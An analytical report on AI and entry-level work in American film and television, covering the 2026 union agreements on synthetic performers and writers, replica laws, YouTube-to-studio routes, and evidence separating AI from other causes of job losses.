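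Robichaux's story is good evidence that one reading job launched both Robichaux's career and that of the reader, who became a producer on *The Brutalist*. A script-reading program might have picked out the same script, but it would not have given the reader that start. In the earlier example, software doubled the number of excellent scripts found and halved the work for readers, so it could help new writers get discovered while reducing the work that gives future producers their start.

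But successful producers may have begun as assistants because no other jobs were open to beginners, so their careers do not prove that they needed the experience. Robichaux would need to show that companies using AI to read scripts or take notes hire fewer assistants than similar companies without it, and that people who miss out on those jobs are less likely to become writers or producers by another route.

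Mann and Elsakr would need to show that the higher-level jobs exist and that employers give them to people without credits. So far, evidence from other industries does not support them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI removed tasks exposed to AI from their adverts for junior jobs, but found no measurable shift of senior tasks into those jobs. Promotions rose slightly, which helps people who already work at those firms.

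Newcomers would also need somewhere to learn the higher-level work. Rayo suggests that universities could prepare students to be more useful than AI from their first day at work. Garicano's essay mentions industry-wide training schemes and public subsidies, such as Singapore's refunds of up to 90% of wage costs for certified training. A studio consortium could similarly pay for assistants, since its members all hire from the same pool. Without such support, starting at a higher level would favour people who can afford film school or years of unpaid practice. Brian Justie, a researcher at the UCLA Labor Center, told TheWrap that AI could "accelerate the existing dynamics" in a business that already depends heavily on contacts.

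At the discussion that prompted the article, according to TheWrap's *AI in Hollywood*, Mann also made the broader argument that AI could cut production costs, let studios bet on a wider range of projects and so create more jobs. The new jobs could outweigh the loss of some assistant jobs if studios spent the savings on additional films and series. Beginners would gain little if studios kept the savings or gave the extra projects to writers they already knew.

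Mann and Elsakr work for companies that sell AI tools, and Robichaux makes a living from the work those tools might do. Shows that use software for notes but keep a writers' assistant could help show who is right. If Elsakr is, those assistants should pitch more, write their first episode sooner and join the staff earlier than assistants on similar shows who still spend the day typing notes.

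## What union contracts and laws allow

American law lets a producer give a one-line part to a synthetic performer. A producer who has signed the actors' agreement, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, must first notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it, and may have to defend the choice before an arbitrator. That is a lot of work to save about $300 on a part like the barista in the earlier example. A producer who has not signed has none of these duties.

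### A synthetic barista, step by step

The rules apply only if the barista counts as a "Synthetic". The Association of Talent Agents' summary of the agreement gives five conditions, and a character that fails any of them falls outside the definition:

| Condition | If the character fails it |
|---|---|
| Generative AI created it | Rules on Synthetics do not cover conventional animation |
| The producer has hired no human for the role | The usual terms cover that performer |
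| It is meant to look like a real performer, and clearly does | An obvious cartoon or robot is exempt |
| Nobody can recognise it as a particular performer | Replica rules apply, including consent |
| No real person supplies its voice | The character is exempt, but the voice actor must be paid |

Under SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin, a producer needs a performer's consent if a prompt names the performer and one of their facial features, and the result includes even one recognisable feature, such as their nose or mouth.

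The voice condition is the easiest to exploit. A producer could hire one actor to record the lines of several generated characters, and none of them would be a Synthetic. If one day's pay covered all the voices, the earlier cost figures imply that this would be cheaper than hiring a separate actor for each part once there were six characters. A café scene would rarely have that many speaking parts, but a hospital drama might.

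If the barista is a Synthetic, the producer has to notify the union and bargain over "any appropriate considerations". The summary mentions a strict schedule but gives no number of days. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that he expected the process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. A casting director can find a human actor for the part in a day. The producer could avoid delaying the shoot by generating the barista after filming, but would risk ending up with a café scene that has no barista.

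The producer then has to show that the barista brings the film "significant additional value". In the summary, this test is only a statement of what producers "do not intend" to do, although press reports describe it as a firm promise. The union can still take violations of any of these commitments to arbitration, but an arbitrator would have to decide what it means to violate a statement of intent.

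Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland's examples are a stunt too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, and a character who is itself artificial, and a barista fits neither. The $300 saved is hardly significant in a production that pays union scale, even if a producer argued that it would improve the rest of the film.

The producer must also show that the Synthetic adds significant value compared with a digital replica. This rules out many safety arguments for using a Synthetic, because a replica of a union member can also perform a dangerous stunt without risk to the actor. But the requirement protects union members' income better than it protects newcomers, because if the producer uses a replica of an established actor, that actor is paid but no beginner gains experience from the part.

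### Why uncapped damages matter

If the union wins in arbitration, the damages can exceed what a human would have earned. If they were capped at that amount, a producer might do better by ignoring the rules.

Suppose the union could win at most $1,565, the cost of a human barista. A producer who saved $300 by skipping the notice would come out ahead on average if the union had less than a 19% chance of finding out and winning. If an artist needed one hour per shot instead of four, the saving would grow to about $975 and the threshold would rise to 62%. If an arbitrator could award $20,000, an invented figure, the thresholds would fall to 1.5% and 5%. The calculation leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which would also deter a producer.

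Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty about how an arbitrator will interpret the test is itself a deterrent. That is plausible while synthetic performers save producers little money. But the first award will remove much of the uncertainty, and a small one would encourage other producers to use them.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the deal with 91.42% of the vote, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), but only 19.3% of those eligible voted. The trade report *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* says that some members wanted tighter restrictions and warned that the studios would face little constraint, and that the union can't strike over synthetic performers until 2030.

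The studios proposed the four-year term, which is a year longer than usual. That is a long time for rules on AI, which took over most new Chinese micro-dramas in about a year.

### Productions outside the rules

The agreement protects performers least in the kinds of production where synthetic performers are cheapest, such as micro-dramas. If an AMPTP company starts making micro-dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, it may publish recommendations for performers negotiating for themselves. Until then, micro-dramas come under separate terms for online productions, which omit some of the usual protections. It is unclear from the summary whether the rules on Synthetics still apply.

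SAG-AFTRA's contracts bind only the producers who sign them. The union bars its members from working for producers who haven't signed, which puts pressure on anyone who wants to hire professional actors. A producer who generates the whole cast with AI doesn't need union members, so this rule gives them no reason to sign.

The rules on AI training also have gaps. A producer that licenses performances for training must notify the union, before or after the deal, only if an unaffiliated company is paying for them and the resulting system will be commercially available to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting, which may cover payment. A studio that trains a private model on its own films does not appear to have to notify the union, so Lionsgate's 2024 plan for a custom model built on its library might not have required notice.

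No use of a Synthetic under the new terms, or arbitration over one, appears to have become public between July and early December 2026. The closest thing to a test is *Misaligned*, the planned film starring Tilly Norwood. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) reports the union's warning to signatories that they must give notice and bargain if they use synthetic performers. Particle6 is a London company, so the agreement binds it only if it has signed.

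Even a signatory might have a good case for making *Misaligned*, because Norwood is to play an AI being, which is one of the justifications Crabtree-Ireland gave. The test could therefore allow a synthetic performer in a lead role but not in a minor role such as a barista.

Television animation has its own SAG-AFTRA contract. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reported in October that members would vote on a new contract with expanded AI terms.

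### The "Tilly Tax"

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a simpler rule, which became known as the "Tilly Tax". A producer who used a synthetic performer would pay the amount a union member would have earned in the role into a fund.

The tax would have removed the financial motive for using synthetic performers in small parts, without the union having to prove anything about value. The synthetic barista would have cost $2,547 ($1,264 plus a day's pay of $1,283), compared with $1,565 for a human.

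Two studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios generally resist writing terms for a technology before it is clear how they will use it. This reluctance contributed to the deadlock over AI in 2023.

The tax would have worked less well for leads. On the earlier figures, a synthetic lead costs about $199,000 to generate, and the tax at union scale for six weeks would have added less than $30,000. A studio hoping to own a popular character for years could easily have paid that. Under the value test, the studio at least has to explain its choice.

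Advertisers accepted something close to the tax in 2025. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025) sets out the terms from the advertisers' side. If a commercial has at least one human in an on-camera principal role, the producer must pay one and a half session fees for each synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions. The producer also owes any fees a human would have received for continued use of the advert. A synthetic performer therefore costs 50% more than a human in session fees and contributions, excluding the cost of generating it.

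If every performer in the commercial is synthetic, the producer and the union negotiate the contribution, "if any". An advertiser who replaces all four actors in a commercial might therefore negotiate a lower total than one who replaces three and owes a fixed amount for each. According to ILN IP Insider, the fees benefit the union's members collectively. They do not go to the person who would have had the job, who may not be a member yet.

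### Replicas of extras and day players

A producer who wants to scan a performer must give 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if the performer is hired less than 48 hours before the scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's *AI Basics*. The producer must get the performer's consent to a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and must ask again before using the digital replica in another project. A beginner hired the evening before a shoot may get the request along with the job offer, and would find it hard to refuse.

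Software can now build a replica of a performer from ordinary footage of a scene, without a scan. The 2026 agreement gives these replicas the same protections as those made from scans, for both background actors and principals, which closes a loophole that mattered for small roles. Producers must also have a business reason for asking to scan someone, though they don't have to give it unless asked.

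Under terms carried over from 2023, a producer who uses a replica made during a job generally pays for the days the performer would have worked. The producer also can't count replicas of extras towards the required number of union background actors. These rules make replicas a poor way to save on wages, but they do little to protect the non-union extras who fill the rest of a large crowd.

Other changes help people who are looking for work. Producers may use audition recordings only for casting, which should stop them from using a beginner's self-taped audition to build a replica. Performers whom a producer invites to record an audition for a regular or recurring role can request a live one by video, but day players do not have that right.

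### A more expensive option

The price of an option affects how willing studios are to try a newcomer. In July 2027, the minimum pay needed to obtain one will rise from three to five times weekly scale, or from about $13,800 to about $22,900 at 2027 rates.

The change will not affect regulars who would have earned more than that. For an unknown actor on a low-budget series, the studio must either pay more or give up its claim on later seasons. The higher minimum is good for newcomers who still get hired, but gives studios another reason to prefer proven actors.

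The agreement also limits how far a studio can demand exclusivity from its lowest-paid regulars. The limits now cover performers earning up to twice weekly scale, and in July 2027 they will extend to those earning up to four times that amount. Newcomers with a long wait between seasons will have more freedom to take a second job, and rival studios will have more chances to see their work.

### What the writers' agreement protects

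The WGA's 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps the AI rules that the union won in its 2023 strike:

- AI cannot be a writer under the contract, and its output does not count as source material. A studio can't generate a draft, hire someone to fix it and pay only the rewrite fee.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.

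These rules protect the pay and credit of writers who have been hired, but they don't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers. The WGA does not represent script readers or writers' assistants, whose tasks are among the easiest to automate, so the rules don't protect them.

The main AI addition in 2026 requires a company to notify the union if it licenses scripts, for payment, to an unaffiliated company to train a commercially available public system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence. WGA's *Know Your Rights* describes the duty as written notice "including any remuneration for writers", which could suggest that writers will be paid, but in the contract itself, WGA (2026), payment is only a subject for discussion. As in the actors' agreement, a studio's private model appears to be exempt.

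Minimum room sizes do more to protect jobs, but they favour experienced writers. WGA's *Showrunners' Guide to 2023 MBA Writers' Room Provisions* shows that three of the required writers must be writer-producers, which leaves no required places for lower-ranked writers in the shortest seasons. The two or three extra places in longer seasons can go to writers of any rank, so a studio could fill them all with veterans. A show is exempt if one writer writes every episode.

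WGA's *The Campaign* lists the union's original proposal of seven writers for an eight-episode season, including four writer-producers. That would have left three places open to junior writers, compared with two under the final deal. For rooms that meet before a studio orders the series, the union asked for six writers, with two places open to junior writers, but got three writers, with no places open to junior writers.

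Where a place is open, beginners are still much cheaper to hire overall. In 2025, the weekly minimum in those early rooms was $7,419 for a staff writer and $15,152 for a writer-producer. Since 2023, studios have also had to pay staff writers a script fee for any episode they write, on top of their weekly pay, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. Studios therefore no longer save on script fees by assigning episodes to their most junior writers.

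The requirement to keep two writers on during filming also leaves out the lowest ranks. The contract excludes story editors and executive story editors from the two positions, and the guide reserves the positions for writer-producers. Written By's *What We Gained* gives Ali Kinney as its example of a writer who benefited, and Kinney was already a co-executive producer on *Ginny & Georgia*. From January 2027, the rule will extend to shows whose writers' room overlaps with filming by up to three weeks. It applies only to series filmed entirely in the United States and Canada, so it will cover fewer shows if production keeps moving abroad.

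The studios also fund a training programme for future showrunners. They will contribute $250,000 in the first year and $275,000 in each of the next three. At the 2025 rate for early rooms, $275,000 would pay two staff writers for about 18 weeks each. The programme is for television writers who have already worked above the level of staff writer, so it helps experienced writers get promoted but doesn't help new writers enter the profession.

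Some less publicised terms may matter more to people starting out. According to the WGA's summary, studios must now guarantee a paid second step to a screenwriter hired for a first draft at up to 225% of the minimum. The previous limit was 200%. This gives lower-paid writers, who are more likely to be new, a second chance to satisfy the studio.

The health plan, by contrast, is making it harder to earn credit towards coverage between jobs. Members could previously earn this credit in any year they qualified for the plan, which took about $47,000 in earnings. From January 2027, they will need to earn $200,000. A staff writer who spends 14 weeks in an early room makes about $104,000, so they will no longer earn credit for the gap that usually follows.

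Neither the actors' nor the writers' agreement requires studios to hire newcomers, so a studio could comply with both while hiring only performers and writers it already knows. Both agreements do make it harder or more expensive to replace people with AI, and the WGA agreement also sets a minimum number of writers.

### Laws on synthetic performers and replicas

New York has the most direct law on synthetic performers, but it covers only advertising. Since June 2026, advertisers who knowingly use a synthetic performer have had to disclose it conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These fines are small compared with the cost of a television campaign, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. The law exempts audio adverts, and adverts for films and series if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the film or series does,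 so a trailer for *Misaligned* would probably not need a disclosure.

Two California laws restrict digital replicas of real people, but neither prevents a producer from using a computer-generated face that isn't modeled on anyone. Under the first, in effect since January 2025, a contract term that lets a company use a replica in place of someone's work is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the use in reasonably specific terms and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. This helps non-union beginners, who might otherwise sign away their likeness for a day's pay. The second requires consent from a dead performer's estate for most uses of a replica in films and recordings.

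The federal NO FAKES bill has the same limit. It would give everyone a national right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. SAG-AFTRA dates the first draft to October 2023 and says it worked on the bill with the trade associations for record companies and film studios. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, and it does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

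Replicas are restricted and invented faces are mostly unregulated, so a producer who wants to avoid legal trouble has some reason to invent a performer instead of copying one. The union agreement encourages signatories to do the opposite, because it treats a replica as preferable to a Synthetic.

### Copyright and the Oscars

Copyright law makes synthetic stars less attractive to own. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a person does not become the author of an AI system's output just by writing prompts. Two months later, a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. A studio can still protect what people contribute, such as the script, the editing or an artist's original drawing of the character.

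A studio that generated its star's face from prompts alone might therefore be unable to stop a rival from using the same face. It could trademark the character's name, but that would not give it full control of the performance. Human contributions strengthen its claim, so studios have a legal reason to keep artists and perhaps motion-capture actors involved. That reason is much weaker for a minor synthetic character, such as a barista, which nobody is likely to copy.

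In May 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, announced new rules under which a synthetic actor cannot win and a screenplay must be "human-authored" to be considered, according to a news report, *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes*. Filmmakers may still use AI tools. The rules give studios a reason to cast humans as the leads of prestige films, but hardly affect crowds and one-line parts, which don't win acting awards. For writers, the hard cases will be generated drafts that a person then heavily revised.

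## Routes into the industry that bypass the studios

Even if studios are giving beginners fewer chances, other people may be giving them more. The best evidence is three horror films from 2026 whose directors had built an audience on YouTube. Together the films took nearly $1 billion.

| Film and director | Work online | Cost | Gross | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Iron Lung*, Mark Fischbach | "Markiplier", a channel with nearly 39 million subscribers | Unconfirmed | About $50 million | Fischbach |
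| *Obsession*, Curry Barker | Comedy sketches, a short and an $800 feature | $750,000 | About $525 million | Independent producers, then Focus Features |
| *Backrooms*, Kane Parsons | A horror series he began at 16 | $10 million | Over $400 million | A24 and Chernin Entertainment |

### Three paths from YouTube

Barker moved from Alabama to Los Angeles at 18 and spent a year at film school, where he met Cooper Tomlinson, and the two began posting comedy sketches online. Associated Press' *‘Obsession’ is a sensation* (2026) reports that Barker's 2023 short *The Chair* interested a production company, which suggested a feature version. Barker proposed *Obsession* instead, using many of the same ideas. Meanwhile, he spent $800 making *Milk & Serial*, a 62-minute horror film shot to look like amateur video. He couldn't find a distributor, so he put it on YouTube, where it went viral and got him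 an agent.

*Obsession* played at the Toronto film festival in September 2025. Universal's Focus Features then bought it for more than $15 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *'Obsession' Is Focus Features' Highest-Grossing Film With 224 Million Dollars* (2026). That was at least 20 times its budget. By July 2026 it had earned more than any other film made for under $1 million, according to Fuster's *'Obsession' Passes $400 Million Worldwide* (2026).

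A studio backed Parsons from an earlier stage. A24 hired him to turn his YouTube series, set in endless yellow corridors, into a feature. He became the youngest director in the company's history, according to Dolhin (2026), in *Backrooms*.

Fischbach is the only one of the three who worked without a studio. He wrote, directed, edited and starred in *Iron Lung*, a video game adaptation that his own company financed and distributed, according to *'Iron Lung' Director Markiplier on How His Place in Hollywood Has Evolved* (Eddy, 2026). Few beginners could raise even a tenth of the $6 million budget that the horror blog Malevolentdark reports in *Iron Lung (2026)*, though no stronger source seems to confirm that figure.

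Barker and Parsons skipped entry-level jobs more than they skipped the studios, since both still needed a company to put their films in cinemas.

### What the distributors paid for

Focus took little risk on Barker's talent because it could watch the finished film with a festival audience before making an offer. Barker and a few small producers had already paid to make it. A24 took a bigger risk on Parsons, whose videos showed that he could frighten people but not that he could run a film set with experienced actors.

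Distributors may also be paying for a creator's existing fans. YouTube's chief business officer, Mary Ellen Coe, said creators build "incredible fandoms" who turn up at the box office (Cobb, 2026, *Why YouTube Isn’t Afraid of Creators Leaving*). A fan-led campaign helped bring *The Amazing Digital Circus*, an animated YouTube series, to cinemas (Fuster, 2026, *How 'The Amazing Digital Circus' Added to the Box Office's YouTube Bonanza*).

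Fans could account for most of the success of *Iron Lung*, which took about $1.30 for each of Fischbach's subscribers, but not for that of *Obsession*. Barker and Tomlinson's channel has about 1.7 million subscribers even now, so the film took roughly $300 for each one. It opened with $17 million and earned more in its second weekend, which suggests that people were recommending it to others who had never heard of Barker.

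A24 is now paying heavily to keep Parsons. In December 2026 he signed a three-year "first-look" deal, which lets the company consider his projects before its rivals. Inquisitr's *'Backrooms' director Kane Parsons signs $20 million A24 film and TV deal* (2026) says that Variety confirmed the deal's $20 million figure, though A24 declined to comment. Parsons would reportedly get another $30 million to direct a sequel, three times the first film's budget. A further $20 million would depend on A24 producing an original film he is writing.

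This fits Terviö's account of why discovering talent pays badly. But A24 also kept its share of the profit from *Backrooms*. A new director's first film can be a hit that covers the cost of trying them out. A studio has no such prospect when it gives a new actor one line as a barista. Companies may therefore keep looking for new directors even if they lose interest in trying new day players.

### Directors gained more than unknown actors

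The two leads in *Obsession* were new to most cinemagoers, but both had substantial television credits. Michael Johnston had played a recurring character in MTV's *Teen Wolf* from 2015 to 2017 (Ellerton, 2026, *Michael Johnston Announces a Queer Project After Obsession's Success*). Inde Navarrette had worked on *13 Reasons Why* and *Superman & Lois* before this, her first starring film role (McCarthy, 2026, *Corned Beef and 'Obsession' Confessions With Inde Navarrette*).

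Both quickly got offers of bigger work:

- By late July 2026 Johnston was in talks to join *The Mummy 4*, according to Fuster (2026), in *'Obsession' Star Michael Johnston in Talks to Join 'Mummy 4' At Universal*.
- In August Marvel cast Navarrette as Rogue in *X-Men*, as Meenan (2026) reports in *Marvel's X-Men Has Cast The Right Actor To Finally Get Rogue Right*.
- Navarrette will also star in and help produce a thriller for Apple, according to Viply's *'Obsession'-Star Inde Navarrette ergattert Hauptrolle in wildem Sci-Fi-Thriller* (2026).

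Television had discovered these actors before the film promoted them. If television stops giving small parts to beginners, the next director with a $750,000 budget will have fewer experienced and affordable actors to choose from.

Cooper Tomlinson is the clearest case of a performer who started out online. He acted in and helped produce *Obsession*, and in November he joined the cast of *Seeker* (Boccella, 2026, *New Thriller SEEKER Adds Jessica Rothe & OBSESSION's Cooper Tomlinson*). He had been making videos with the director of *Obsession* for years, so his route is hard to copy for someone without that kind of connection.

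*Backrooms* had a bigger budget and better-known leads, Chiwetel Ejiofor and Renate Reinsve. Fischbach played the lead in *Iron Lung*. The main actor in each of the three films already had credits or an online following.

For writers, the route mostly suits people who also direct. Barker and Fischbach wrote the films they made, but someone who only writes can't expect a script to draw an audience on YouTube. The numbers are also small, and even a dozen new directors a year from YouTube would replace few of the junior writing jobs that television has lost.

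### Micro-dramas made in America

Micro-dramas offer actors a paid part on a set with a professional crew, which most online video does not. They also need many leads. The producer Fancy estimated that 30 to 40 micro-dramas were shot in Los Angeles each month in 2024 and 2025. Assuming two leads per title, that would be roughly 840 leading parts a year. The 20 biggest films of 2024 had a total of 28 live-action leading parts.

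The pay is modest. In October 2025 SAG-AFTRA introduced a contract for vertical series with budgets under $300,000, but many productions are non-union, and nobody seems to publish systematic figures for their pay or hours. The union's $257 day rate for ultra-low-budget films gives a rough idea of what such budgets allow. At that rate, an actor who led one eight-day production every month would earn just under $25,000 a year.

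Even this work may be disappearing. Fancy puts a good month of 2026 at eight shoots, which would mean about 190 leading parts a year. The fall may be due to AI, to lower investment or to production moving elsewhere.

It is unknown whether micro-dramas lead to better jobs, because no published study appears to have followed their American casts into later work. Anyone with a list of titles could check the actors' credits on IMDb. A fair study would include everyone who played a lead in a micro-drama in 2024, even those who later quit acting, and compare them with actors who got their first speaking role in a television series that year.

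### AI-made films by newcomers

Supporters of AI argue that it will give many more people the chance that Barker and Parsons had. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, write that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work whose surface quality "sits on a continuum" with a full studio's output in 2020. Woodbridge runs a British studio that uses these tools, so he knows them well and has a stake in them. The claim is vague, because a phone video is on that continuum too. The book also argues that once anyone can make polished images, work will sell on taste and intent. If so, AI would help newcomers make a film without making it much easier to stand out.

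AI can also cost more than filming when the story is simple and about people. *Milk & Serial* runs for 62 minutes, or 744 five-second shots. Under the assumptions in the earlier café example, generating every shot with Seedance would cost about $51,000, or about $17,000 with cheap previews. At four hours per shot, one person would have to work full-time for nearly a year and a half. Barker and Tomlinson made the film for $800 in four months by acting in it themselves. A newcomer who accepted rougher results than the café example assumed could spend less time and money, and AI compares much better with filming when the story needs a spaceship or a battle.

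None of the three directors owed their start to generative AI. Parsons began his series in early 2022, before video models could produce usable scenes. Cheap cameras, ordinary effects software and free distribution were enough. In China, by contrast, small teams have found large audiences with AI dramas.

AI film festivals offer newcomers some attention. Runway's festival received about 300 entries in 2023 and about 6,000 in 2025, when it chose ten finalists, or about one in 600 entries, and gave the winner $15,000. That prize would not have covered the lower cost estimate for an hour-long film, though most entries are short and cost far less. Runway sells the software, so it has a reason to celebrate the films whether or not anyone hires the filmmakers.

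There appears to be no well-documented case of an American studio hiring someone without earlier credits on the strength of an AI-made film. One case would show that the route exists, but it would take dozens every year, including some for actors, to show that it makes up for lost entry-level jobs.

### Who pays when the trial fails

An entry job, such as a day player's role, pays a beginner even if nothing comes of it. People who make their own films bear the loss themselves if nothing comes of the work.

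The $800 budget of *Milk & Serial* leaves out the value of its creators' time. If Barker and Tomlinson each worked 20 hours a week for four months, their time would have been worth about $11,600 at $17 an hour, roughly California's minimum wage. Including it would bring the film's cost to about 15 times the stated budget, even without counting the years they spent making sketches. As in the earlier model, most people who take this gamble will lose. Someone with savings or free housing can try several times, while someone supporting a family may not be able to try once.

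Online audiences and incomes are very unequal. Mathias Bärtl found in a 2018 study of YouTube that about 3% of channels received 85% of the views. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that about 4% of the world's 50 million online creators earned more than $100,000 a year. Many of the others never meant to make a living online, so these figures exaggerate how often serious attempts fail.

Acting has always had long odds too. The difference is that somebody paid most of the performers whose careers lasted only a year.

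The traditional route also favoured people with money and contacts. It is hard to live in Los Angeles on an assistant's pay for long without financial help. Valerie Chu could afford a string of internships, and Ariel Karlin already knew one of the creators of *Hacks*. The online route is more open in that respect. Barker, whose parents were a graphic designer and a nurse practitioner, attracted a producer with his short film without an introduction from anyone in the business.

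But contacts are starting to matter online too. Fischbach told IndieWire that he now plays "matchmaker" between studios and creators he knows, including friends who want to direct for the first time. This is generous, but it relies on personal connections, as Hollywood always has. Nobody seems to have compared the family backgrounds of online filmmakers with those of assistants and staff writers, so it is unclear which route is fairer overall.

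The two routes teach different skills. A person who makes videos alone learns to finish projects and to notice when viewers get bored. They can also fail without losing much and try again the next week, much as Bogart could under his studio contract. They get less practice at writing to someone else's plan, which is most of a staff writer's job, or at directing actors who aren't their friends. Fischbach said he "did too much myself" on *Iron Lung* and was willing to give up some control next time.

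Later films will show how much this matters. Barker's next film, *Anything but Ghosts*, is due in May 2027 and has a budget of $5 million, nearly seven times that of *Obsession*. Barker and Tomlinson play the leads, and the supporting cast includes Bryce Dallas Howard and Aaron Paul.

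## Telling AI's effect from other causes

American film and television had several other problems when openings for newcomers fell, and most of them began before AI could do a beginner's job. Measuring how much of the fall is due to AI requires working out when each cause began, then comparing the jobs AI can do with similar jobs it can't.

### Five causes besides AI

The streaming boom ended first. *A Hollywood Reset* (Klowden and Waddoups, 2025), a report from the Milken Institute, an American think tank, shows that filming and entertainment jobs in California both began to fall steeply in mid-2022. Studios had ordered shows assuming that streaming would keep growing quickly. Streaming revenue grew about 26% a year between 2019 and 2023, or 150% in total, but a forecast for the next five years implied growth of only about 5% a year. Scripted productions shot in Los Angeles County fell from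 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*.

Writers and then actors went on strike between May and November 2023. Work did not recover after the strikes ended, which suggests they were not the main cause of the decline. Los Angeles sound stages were 63% full in 2024, compared with 69% in 2023 and more than 90% in normal times. The Washington Times (2026) reports that shoot days, a measure of filming on location, fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025.

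Income from cable channels and DVDs had been shrinking for years, and streaming has not replaced it. That decline was too gradual to explain a sudden fall in 2022, and nobody seems to have estimated how many jobs it eliminated. But it left studios with less profit to cover their losses on streaming.

Filming abroad also became cheaper. At the exchange rates Klowden and Waddoups give, spending £10 million on a production in Britain cost an American studio about $16.5 million in 2015 and about $12.5 million in 2025. Foreign subsidies reduce the cost further, and the major studios have already moved a large share of their jobs out of the United States. Klowden and Waddoups want California to offer bigger tax credits, so they have a reason to stress costs, but the exchange rates are easy to check.

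Mergers are the most recent of the five causes. Thoelcke (2026) argues in *Hollywood Is Blaming AI for Its Job Losses. Merger Paperwork Says Otherwise* that merger debt explains studio job cuts better than AI does. The article is weak evidence because it is short and appeared on an investment site, but a merged company does have interest to pay and duplicate staff to cut. Paramount agreed to buy Warner only in February 2026, so that deal can't explain earlier losses.

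### When AI tools became usable

| Work | When AI became practical | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Script summaries and rough drafts | Late 2022 to 2023 | ChatGPT, then models that could read a whole script |
| Voices and dubbing | Early 2023 | Voice imitation that took little effort |
| Commercials | Mid-2025 | Kalshi's AI-generated television advert |
| Crowds | About 2000 with older effects, 2025 with generative video | *Gladiator*'s digital spectators |
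| One-line parts | 2026, at roughly the cost of an actor | No known use by a major studio |
| Supporting parts and leads | Not yet in ordinary productions | *Misaligned*, still unreleased |

A tool can exist for years before it affects hiring. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that software could already make a famous voice appear to say anything, but that workers were not losing their jobs in large numbers. Amazon did not start offering AI-aided dubbing until two years later.

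The big fall in television writing jobs came in the 2023–24 season, too early for AI to be a plausible main cause. Most of the loss came from a drop in the number of series, and software that can summarise scripts gives studios no reason to cancel a series. The writers' strike also disrupted that season, and the contract that ended it limited studios' use of AI. WGA West had good reason to warn about AI, but in its April 2025 letter about the losses it blamed companies for cutting spending to satisfy Wall Street.

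Employment figures for Los Angeles show a similar pattern. The county had about 142,000 film and sound recording jobs in 2022 and about 100,000 by late 2024. Duke University puts the fall in production jobs from October 2022 to February 2026 at just over 35%. If both figures describe the same workforce, about 50,000 jobs were lost in total, roughly five-sixths of them before 2025, when video models first became good enough to generate a talking character for a television advert.

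### What this leaves open for 2025 and 2026

On those figures, AI would account for only about a sixth of the local loss since 2022 even if it had caused every job lost after 2024. But that limit applies only to net losses. AI could also have prevented a recovery that would have replaced some jobs lost earlier, and employment totals can't show whether it did.

Film and television employment has continued to fall while AI tools have improved. Politano (2026) calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that the American industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its total. In summer 2026, employment was at its lowest since the 2008 recession. Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound recording jobs in the year to May 2026, according to state figures reported by People Matters.

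Filming in Los Angeles was about 7% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, based on FilmLA's quarterly counts. The latest count, for July to September, was 4,171 shoot days, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). The 7% figure may overstate the decline in work for new actors. Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* that reality television drove the second-quarter fall while dramas held up, and reality shows have few parts for actors.

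Studios are also hiring people to work on AI. In late June 2026, nearly 30 of 250 vacancies at the main studios were related to AI, according to a Los Angeles Times count cited in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026). These adverts show that studios plan to use the technology, but not which jobs it will replace.

### Studies of AI and screen employment

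Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reaches the firmest conclusion. California has lost 114,000 creative jobs since late 2022, including 29.6% of those in film, television and sound, and the college concludes that AI is not responsible. It first divided the losses into parts:

1. It worked out how California's creative employment would have changed if it had followed the whole American economy.
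2. It adjusted for how each creative industry had performed nationally.
3. It attributed the remaining gap, about 57,000 jobs, to conditions in California.

The college then checked whether California had done worst in the industries most exposed to AI and found it had not. This is good evidence that AI did not affect California more than other states, but it can't rule out a national effect. If AI had cut film jobs by 10% in every state, the second step would have counted the whole loss as a national decline in the industry.

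Using three published measures of exposure to AI, Otis College also found that the most exposed quarter of occupations had gained jobs. Writers and artists gained jobs, while actors lost them. But all three measures predate video models that can generate a speaking character, so they understate actors' current exposure. The figure for writers covers writers of every kind, so it is weak evidence about television staff writers.

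The college's interviews give some reason to worry about junior jobs. One video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, but that management had "heard all about these great tools". The interviews covered effects, animation, editing and software, but not acting or screenwriting. Overall, the study supports the conclusion that AI was probably not the main cause of California's losses up to 2025, which is a narrower claim than its headline makes.

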